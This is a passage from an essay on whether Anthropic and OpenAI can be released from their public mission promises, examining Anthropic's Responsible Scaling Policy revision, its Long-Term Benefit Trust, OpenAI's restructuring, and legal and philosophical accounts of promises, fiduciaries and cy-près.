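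SB 53's rule on changes may not cover Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. If only Anthropic's compliance framework counts as its framework under the law, the company could rewrite the policy without giving California a justification. The policy itself requires Anthropic to publish and log changes, but the board can amend that requirement too.

### Do fixed rules age badly?

The companies' best reply is that nobody can write good rules for a technology that changes this fast. Anthropic has noted that in 2023 large language models were essentially used for chat. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own. A company bound to its 2023 rules might assign its best security staff to a threat that turned out to be minor and neglect one that nobody foresaw.

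Karnofsky thought the old policy had begun to cause this kind of harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher danger thresholds within two years. He saw no realistic way to build the required protections by then without pausing, perhaps for years. Staff therefore knew that admitting a model had crossed a threshold could badly damage the company. He didn't think their judgments had been unreasonable, but he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models were less capable or the safeguards better than they were.

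This is a strong objection to the old pledge, because the public depends on Anthropic to report danger honestly, and a pledge that leaves the company worse off for doing so may make people less safe. Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they preferred an honest account of Anthropic's limits to a pledge it wouldn't keep. They still worried that dropping the old pledge made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

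Critics objected more to what Anthropic had let people believe than to its reasoning. In the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses was tied to resist the Sirens. The same critic argued that a company that can change a policy at any time hasn't committed to it, and that Anthropic should have presented the policy as an internal document published for transparency. Another said that people had relied on the pledge when choosing their careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, or who had made important plans because of those promises.

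Karnofsky partly accepted the first complaint, writing that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression that it could not go back on its commitments, although it had always been able to revise the policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi pointed out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. That may explain why he felt less bound by them, but Anthropic is still the company that made them.

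Karnofsky also denied that Anthropic could revise the policy "anytime", saying this revision had taken a year of hard work. He wanted some resistance to future changes, though less than he had met, and thought it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons". But the resistance he described came mostly from inside the company, and people there also decided when it should end. One commenter pointed out that Dario Amodei, who as chief executive has to propose any change, was due to become a billionaire when Anthropic sold shares to the public.

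Rules can be flexible without the company alone having the power to change them. Anthropic could let its board make technical updates but require the trustees' consent to weaken a commitment. It already trusts the trustees to decide whether it may release a risky model on the grounds that its rivals are just as dangerous, which is at least as hard a judgment. Deciding which changes count as weakening would be difficult. Anthropic called it a "minor revision" when it excluded more insiders from its security standard in May 2025, but the trustees might have disagreed.

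## Whether any holder of these powers could release a lab from its promise

Investors, founders, trustees, directors and state officials each have some power over the commitments of Anthropic or OpenAI. If the companies' missions are promises to humanity, there is a short argument that none of these people could release them:

1. Only the promisee, or someone the promisee has authorised, can release a promisor.
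2. Humanity is the promisee, and it has not authorised any of these people to release the companies.
3. So none of them can release a company from its promise to humanity. If they validly amend its mission, they end the legal commitment but not the moral one.

The conclusion is only that a vote or a signature cannot remove all of humanity's grounds for complaint. It still allows a company to break its promise in an emergency, or to stop acting on a promise that no longer has a point.

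### Can anyone else release a promisor?

Owens, Scanlon and Molina all say that the promisee holds the power of release. But the law sometimes lets people give up claims that belong to others. In an American class action, a few people sue on behalf of a large group, and a settlement can end the legal claims of members who never agreed to it. Perhaps someone could release a company on humanity's behalf in a similar way.

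Courts allow this only if the people who sue share the group's interests and a judge holds a hearing and finds the settlement fair. When the case is about money, members normally get notice and can opt out. In *Amchem Products v. Windsor* (1997), the US Supreme Court blocked a huge asbestos settlement, partly because the same people had represented two groups with different interests. Those who were already ill wanted generous payments at once, while those who might fall ill decades later needed the money to last.

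Humanity is divided in much the same way. People alive today may want new medicines from AI as soon as possible, while people born in a century would gain little from the rush and could lose everything in a catastrophe. No company has a procedure that gives each group a separate voice. So a more accurate condition for release is the promisee's authority or, if the promisee can't act, a fair procedure that protects its interests. None of the routes for changing the companies' missions meets it either.

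It is also unclear whether a company makes one promise to humanity as a group or a separate promise to each person. In 2025 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton backed a public letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring. NBC DFW quoted him as saying he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted the company to "execute that mission instead of enriching their investors". If OpenAI made a separate promise to each person, Hinton was one of those people, and he was insisting that the company keep its promise. He could later release OpenAI from its promise to him, but not from its promises to others. If OpenAI made one promise to humanity as a group, the group would have to decide whether to release the company, and humanity has no way to make that decision.

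If so, a promise to humanity could never end by release, however badly it aged, which seems absurd. But a mission to benefit humanity is general enough to allow most of the changes a sensible company would want. A specific promise can also lapse without release. If the whole village moves to the coast, the well-owner needn't pump water to empty houses. There might still be cases where a promise matters, keeping it is very expensive, and nobody can release the company. That is uncomfortable, but the company could have avoided it by making its promise to a body that could grant or refuse release.

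### Whom the holders represent

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished a representative's authority to act from whether the representative acts in people's interests. A lawyer with your signed instruction has your authority even if she does a bad job. A neighbour who puts out a fire in your kitchen serves your interests without your authority. Both are sometimes described as acting "for" you, but only the lawyer could settle a legal dispute on your behalf.

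The table compares six holders of power over the companies' commitments.

| Holder | Who appointed them | Whom they must serve | What they could gain from a change | Who can remove them | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Nobody; they bought shares | Mostly themselves, when they vote | Higher profits | Nobody; they leave by selling | Themselves or their clients |
| Anthropic's founders | Themselves | Mostly themselves, when they vote; the two on the board also have directors' duties | Money, control, a lead over rivals | Nobody outside Founder LLC, as far as is known | Themselves |
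| Anthropic's trustees | Earlier trustees; the board chose the first five | The Trust's purpose, which balances three interests | No profits, but perhaps a job | Probably the founders and employees together | Nobody, since the Trust has no beneficiaries |
| The OpenAI Foundation's directors | Presumably earlier directors | The Foundation, its mission and the public | A richer Foundation; for most, fewer limits on the company they also direct | Presumably their fellow directors | Humanity's interests, without its authority |
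| Attorneys general | Voters in California and Delaware | Their state's public and the beneficiaries of charities they supervise | Jobs, tax revenue, votes | Those voters | Their state, and charities' beneficiaries in court |
| Courts | Governors, presidents or voters, depending on the court | The law | Nothing, if the judge has no conflict of interest | Legislatures by impeachment, and voters in some states | Nobody |

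Investors and founders have the weakest claim to speak for humanity, and they don't usually make one. Their votes come from owning shares or starting the company. Anthropic warned investors that the interests of the Trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other stockholders, according to UA.News. If the founders may not represent the other stockholders, they can hardly represent everyone else.

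Anthropic's trustees look more promising because they have no financial stake in the company. The newest, Christopher Stubbs, said that "as a grandfather" he wanted to help ensure that AI served humanity in the long term. But wanting to serve humanity doesn't give him the authority to act on its behalf. The job is also narrower than the Trust's name suggests. The trustees choose directors and give advice, but according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus states that they have no authority to run the company day to day or set its strategy.

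A trustee who owns no shares in the company can still gain from it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the Trust in August 2026, about seven months after joining it, to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he did his work as trustee badly. But if trustees can move into senior jobs at the company, a trustee who hopes for one has a reason not to annoy its managers.

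Apart from some judges, the attorneys general are the only holders of these powers whom the public elects. But California has about 39 million people and Delaware about one million, together roughly one in 200 people worldwide. Suppose OpenAI told a future attorney general of California that it would move thousands of jobs to Texas unless he agreed to end the 2025 memorandum. His voters might reasonably want him to agree, to keep the jobs. A nurse in Lagos, who can't vote in California, would lose a safeguard and get nothing in return.

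The attorneys general don't need her authority to enforce OpenAI's mission, though, because it generally takes less authority to protect what belongs to someone than to give it up. For example, a passer-by may pull a stranger's child out of a river without asking anyone, but may not sell the child's bicycle. When the attorneys general spoke about their agreements with OpenAI, they described protection, and neither claimed a power to excuse OpenAI from its mission. Not for Private Gain quoted Rob Bonta as promising to keep "a close eye on OpenAI to ensure ongoing adherence to its charitable mission", and Kathy Jennings as being "not shy to go into the courtroom to benefit the public".

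Courts have more power than attorneys general to change a charity's purposes. Under a doctrine called cy-près, from the French for "as near as possible", a court can change the purpose of a charitable gift if the original has become impossible, impractical or unlawful. If someone left money to treat a disease that doctors then wiped out, a judge could redirect the money to treating a similar disease. But the judge has to stay close to what the giver wanted, and can't let the trustees keep the money just because treating patients is expensive. Cy-près therefore replaces an unworkable duty with the nearest workable one. Because the doctrine applies to charitable property, courts could apply it much more easily to the OpenAI Foundation's assets than to Anthropic's mission.

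### If the amendment clause was always there

A defender of the companies could reply that they don't need a release, because anyone can look up how a Delaware corporation changes its purpose, so a promise by such a corporation always meant "until we validly change it". On this view, a company that uses its amendment clause hasn't broken its promise, just as a landlord who gives the two months' notice set out in a lease hasn't broken the lease.

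This reply works only if the clause still binds the company in some way. "You will have water every summer unless I decide otherwise" sounds like a promise but doesn't commit the well-owner to anything. Lawyers call this an illusory promise, and American courts generally won't enforce a bargain in which one side offers nothing else. In *Harris v. Blockbuster* (2009), a federal court in Texas refused to hold customers to an arbitration clause because the video rental company could change its terms whenever it liked. In *In re Halliburton* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court upheld an arbitration programme that the employer could also change, but the employer had to give notice before ending it and couldn't apply changes to disputes it already knew about.

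The argument that a company breaks no promise because it can drop its mission whenever it wants implies that the company never made a promise. In that case, the company should not have asked employees, customers and governments to trust it because of its mission. If it did make a promise, something must limit when it can drop the mission.

Some of the powers described earlier leave a real promise in place. Under Anthropic's old rules, overriding the Trust took up to 85% of the votes, from investors who might disagree with the company's managers and with each other. A well-owner who says "unless my partners vote against it" has made a conditional promise, because she can't be sure how they will vote. Morley and colleagues explained that the required supermajority rose partly because of "the increasing need for commitment" as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. That explanation makes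 sense only if making an override easier to use weakens the commitment.

Other powers come much closer to "unless I decide otherwise". Four of Anthropic's founders can probably supply the stockholder vote for a new purpose, and the founders include the chief executive and the president. The promise still isn't illusory, because the board must propose the change and the Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, nine people can propose a new mission for the company and then approve it for the Foundation. They don't need to persuade anyone outside their boardroom, though an attorney general might stop them in court. Anthropic's board only has to consult the trustees before rewriting the Responsible Scaling Policy.

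A defender who relies on the clause should also consider its purpose. In *Schnell v. Chris-Craft Industries* (1971), a company's managers used a valid power to bring forward the annual meeting, which left their opponents too little time to campaign. The Delaware Supreme Court stopped them, holding that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". The case protected stockholders, and members of the public couldn't use it to challenge an amendment, but its reasoning applies to promises too. Anthropic defended its override as a way to correct an experiment that might go wrong. A reader who accepted that explanation agreed, at most, to corrections. If stockholders used the override because it had become expensive to let the trustees do their job, they would be using it for a purpose that Anthropic had not asked anyone to accept.

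### Hidden clauses and confident statements

The reply is weaker when people can't read the clause. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, reports that in October 2026, when Anthropic's executives were already courting investors, the company still hadn't disclosed the rules that govern the Trust. Anthropic had, however, disclosed in 2023 that an override existed. It would be fair to expect an attentive reader to know that a large group of stockholders could change the Trust, but unfair to expect her to know details she couldn't see, such as who counts towards the vote, what those stockholders may do with the trustees, and whether they may also rewrite the Trust's purpose.

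The well-owner could tell the village that her partnership agreement contains "some exceptions" but keep the agreement secret. The villagers would know that they might not get water in an extraordinary summer. But if the agreement turned out to let the partners cancel the supply whenever a bottling firm made a good offer, the villagers could rightly say that nobody had told them that. A promisor who writes a condition and keeps it secret should bear the risk that people misunderstand it, since she could have prevented the misunderstanding by disclosing the condition.

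Confident public statements can lead people to discount even a warning they have seen. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* observed that Anthropic sometimes stressed that the Trust was an experiment, but mostly pointed to it as a reason to think the company could put safety and the sharing of benefits ahead of profit. If a company mentions a condition once and then repeats the reassurance without it for years, most people will remember the reassurance.

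Anthropic gave investors much clearer warnings. Lichtenberg quoted a warning in the prospectus that buyers of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of stockholder votes, "regardless of how they vote". NDTV Profit reported another warning that the company might delay or abandon opportunities because of its public-benefit purpose. Investors get pages of risk factors because securities law punishes companies that mislead them. No law requires a similar page telling humanity who may change the mission and why, though Anthropic could evidently write one.

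Some of Anthropic's public wording supports the defender. Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form gives the board "latitude" to weigh the public benefit, a word that permits directors to weigh it but doesn't oblige them to. The prospectus is also public, so anyone who has first heard of Anthropic's mission since October 2026 could have learned at the same time that seven founders have most of the general votes. The founders could therefore say, with some justification, that people who rely on the mission from now on should know who can change it, but they couldn't say that to an employee who joined in 2022.

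### Deciding for someone and giving up her claim

Another reply is that the trustees, directors and officials who look after humanity's interests may also be able to decide when a promise to it should end, since humanity can't meet to decide for itself. Parents already make decisions for children who can't manage their own affairs, and trustees do the same for people who will inherit money.

The law gives fiduciaries a lot of freedom. A trustee who looks after a girl's inheritance can choose the bank, sell one investment and buy another, and pay her school fees but refuse to buy her a pony. He can even settle a debt owed to the trust for less than the full amount if suing for the rest would cost more than it recovered. So a fiduciary can sometimes give up a beneficiary's claim without asking her.

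A trustee can't excuse himself from his own obligations. If he carelessly loses some of a child's money, he can't sign a paper declaring that he owes her nothing. She can forgive him when she grows up, but her consent usually counts only if he has told her the important facts. A court will also be suspicious if he settles a debt that his own business owes the trust, because he is then on both sides of the deal.

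The OpenAI Foundation is poorly placed to release OpenAI from its promise, because this nonprofit, then named OpenAI, Inc., published the Charter in 2018. Its directors have duties to the public, but they also run the organisation that made the promise. If they could release OpenAI by deciding on humanity's behalf that the promise should end, OpenAI could release itself. The nine directors who also oversee the company are even less able to act as a separate party.

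In a statement that accompanied the 2025 letter against the restructuring, former OpenAI employee Nisan Stiennon credited OpenAI for being controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to humanity, and argued that this duty "precludes giving up that control". Someone with a duty to look after something for someone else can usually make many decisions about how to do it, but normally can't decide to stop.

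Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the company, so it would be less obviously improper for them to decide on humanity's behalf. But their authority comes from an agreement with Anthropic that requires them to balance humanity's interests against investors'. This makes them an odd choice to release the company from a promise to humanity, much as a lawyer would be an odd choice to settle a client's claim if her contract required her to give proper weight to the other side's profits.

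An attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries in court and isn't on the company's side of the promise, so if anyone could release OpenAI from part of its promise for humanity's sake, he would have the best claim. Suppose Bonta found that a required slow safety test had started to hide dangers by giving false reassurance. He could agree to replace it and defend the decision entirely by its effect on the people the charity exists to help. That would be a decision about how to carry out the duty. If he dropped the test because OpenAI had agreed to stay in San Francisco, he would be giving up something owed to humanity in exchange for a benefit to California.

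This gives a test for any fiduciary who agrees to a change. He should be able to justify it to the beneficiary by her interests alone, without mentioning what the company, its investors or his state would get. A decision that passes is legitimate, but it doesn't show that humanity has released the company, because the company still owes humanity what the old rule was meant to achieve.

### Replacing a guardian

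Anthropic defended the stockholder override as a way to remove bad trustees, and that defence doesn't require anyone to speak for humanity. Fried and Reiter's evidence about Ben & Jerry's shows at least that people in a position like the trustees' can do expensive harm, so an override could protect the mission.

The argument from lack of authority is compatible with this. Suppose the well-owner's partners dismiss a manager who has let the pump rust. They don't need the villagers' authority to do so, and the owner still owes the village what she owed before. A company can likewise replace a guardian without trying to release the promisor. Anthropic's documents also separate the two acts, since the directors would, according to the Reuters article on KSL.com, keep their public-benefit duties even if the Trust's share changed hands.

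However, the partners might dismiss a manager because he refused to sell July's water to the bottling firm, and then hire one who would sell it. The village would get no water, even though nobody had amended the promise. This would be a de facto release, and the partners could describe it exactly as they would describe dismissing a careless manager.

To judge whether replacing a guardian protects the promise or weakens it, it helps to know why the guardian lost the job, who chose the successor, and whether the successor has as much power to refuse. If Anthropic's stockholders removed trustees who had ignored their duties for a year, and independent people then chose successors with the same powers, the promise would be better protected. If the founders and employees removed trustees a week after those trustees tried to delay a model, and the founders chose the successors, the public should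 suspect that the founders wanted to get rid of the delay.

The change of OpenAI's board in November 2023 is hard to classify even with these questions. The directors who dismissed Altman said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. An independent review later found a breakdown in trust, but *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that exactly what happened is still disputed. If the old board handled the dismissal badly, there was a case for replacing it with better guardians. But it lost its seats under pressure from employees and investors who wanted the company to carry on, and Altman reportedly had a hand in choosing the new directors. The mission's wording stayed the same throughout, so it can't settle how to classify the change.

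Legislators could make the guardian's job harder to abolish. Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, proposed amending corporate law to require a board-level AI safety committee at AI start-ups. Founders and stockholders could then replace the committee's members but not abolish the committee itself. This would make a de facto release harder, although the people who choose the directors could still pick members who rarely object.

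### One rule, added and removed

OpenAI's certificate requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. Anthropic isn't known to have an equivalent rule. Suppose Anthropic adopts one and OpenAI deletes its own, each by a valid vote and without asking anyone outside the company.

Anthropic's board proposes that directors ignore stockholders' profits whenever they discuss whether a model is safe. Four founders use the Class F share to pass the proposal, and some Class A investors are furious. Humanity hasn't agreed to the change, but it doesn't need to, because Anthropic hasn't tried to get out of its promise. The company still has to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and outsiders can now quote a stricter rule when they think it has failed.

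A patient waiting for a drug that a delayed model would have helped to discover could still object that the new rule makes things worse for her. That is a good reason to explain the change and listen to her. But Anthropic promised responsible development, not the fastest possible development, so the rule is a way of keeping its promise, and she has no right to have Anthropic break that promise for her.

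In a hypothetical case, OpenAI is preparing to list its shares, and bankers say that investors would pay more without the safety rule. Nine directors propose deleting the rule, and the same nine approve the deletion for the Foundation. The mission's wording stays the same. The next year, OpenAI discovers that a new model sometimes helps people attack hospitals' computers, and that fixing the problem would delay the release by three months and cost $6 billion. The old rule would have required the directors to ignore the $6 billion, but after the deletion they may weigh that cost against the risk to hospitals.

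The Foundation could offer a respectable defence of the deletion. If it raised the company's value by $100 billion and the Foundation still owned 26% of the company, the Foundation would have $26 billion more to spend on curing diseases. That might do a great deal of good, perhaps more than the rule would have done. But the Foundation would be compensating humanity for a protection that humanity hadn't agreed to give up. Similarly, even if his passenger might well prefer a taxi, Owens's driver can't replace the promised lift with a taxi fare unless she agrees.

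OpenAI's actual plan in December 2024 was closer to the deletion. Investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control after it briefly dismissed Altman, and the company planned to remove that control to reassure them, according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had raised more than $46 billion in about half a year, and investors could reportedly ask for most of it back if the company restructured too slowly. OpenAI could argue that without the money it would fall behind and have no influence over how AGI turned out.

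That argument may be sincere and even correct, but it shows only that the change would help OpenAI. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) states the difference: "OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but building AGI is not its mission." To show that a change serves the promise better, a company has to explain why people outside it would be safer or better off, including if a rival gets to AGI first. It is a bad sign if the change mainly removes a rule just before that rule would have cost a lot of money.

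Most real changes will be harder to judge than either of these examples. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it gave serious reasons to think that the pledge had distorted its safety judgments, but it also avoided a potentially enormous expense. A company that benefits so much from a change shouldn't be the only one to decide whether the change serves humanity.

### What the company would still owe

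A person can be justified in overriding someone's claim and still owe them something. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into an empty cabin and burns the owner's furniture to stay alive. Almost everyone thinks the hiker was right to do it and should pay for the furniture. A company that changes its mission without humanity's authority may likewise owe something even if the change was justified, and its position is worse if its reasons were poor.

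The lab would owe people notice early enough for them to act on it. If OpenAI told only the attorney general about a new mission, 21 days before approving it, a newspaper could report the change before the approval only if someone leaked it. Public notice would give employees time to object, customers time to leave and legislators time to act. Most of humanity can't be given much more notice than publication, which is a reason to publish the actual wording and not just a favorable summary. Stein-Perlman had to send a request to Delaware to find out what Anthropic's certificate said about the Trust.

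The company would also owe its promisees honest reasons for the change. "We validly amended our certificate" explains how the company made the change but not why. The company should say what it had promised, what it will now do differently, who will gain, and what people who relied on the original promise will lose. If investors demanded the change, it should say so. Karnofsky's account of pressure inside Anthropic was unusually frank in this way, but he published it when the new policy was already in force.

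How much a company must do to make amends for a broken promise would depend on what people did because they believed it. An engineer who turned down a better-paid job to work under a pledge to pause has suffered a definite loss, and Anthropic could at least let her leave without losing shares she had been counting on. A donor could ask for the unspent part of a gift to go to a charity that still has the old purpose. Because these people can speak for themselves, the company should ask them to release it from its promise before assuming that it must break it. They could agree, refuse or set conditions.

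A company cannot compensate all of humanity directly, but it could try to replace the lost protection with the nearest thing it can still provide, much as a court does under cy-près. A company that gave up a promise to pause could pay for outside inspectors with the right to publish what they find. Anthropic might also use its Public Benefit Fund for repair. Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares into the fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. Kahn wrote that the fund might directly support people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lost their jobs to it. That could help many people, but Anthropic would be wrong to treat the money as buying a release from its promise. Money for a laid-off worker does little for someone who was relying on Anthropic not to build a dangerous model.

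The company should also stop asking people to trust it because of the old promise. If OpenAI no longer intends to help a safer rival, it shouldn't leave that commitment on its website, where job applicants and regulators will find it. Removing the commitment wouldn't release OpenAI from it either, but would stop more people from relying on it.

If the reason for the change goes away, the company should go back to what it promised. Anthropic said that it couldn't safely pause while careless competitors kept going. If governments later made every competitor pause under the same conditions, that reason would no longer apply. Likewise, the well-owner should go back to what she promised once the fire is out, even if her partners have since changed the agreement.
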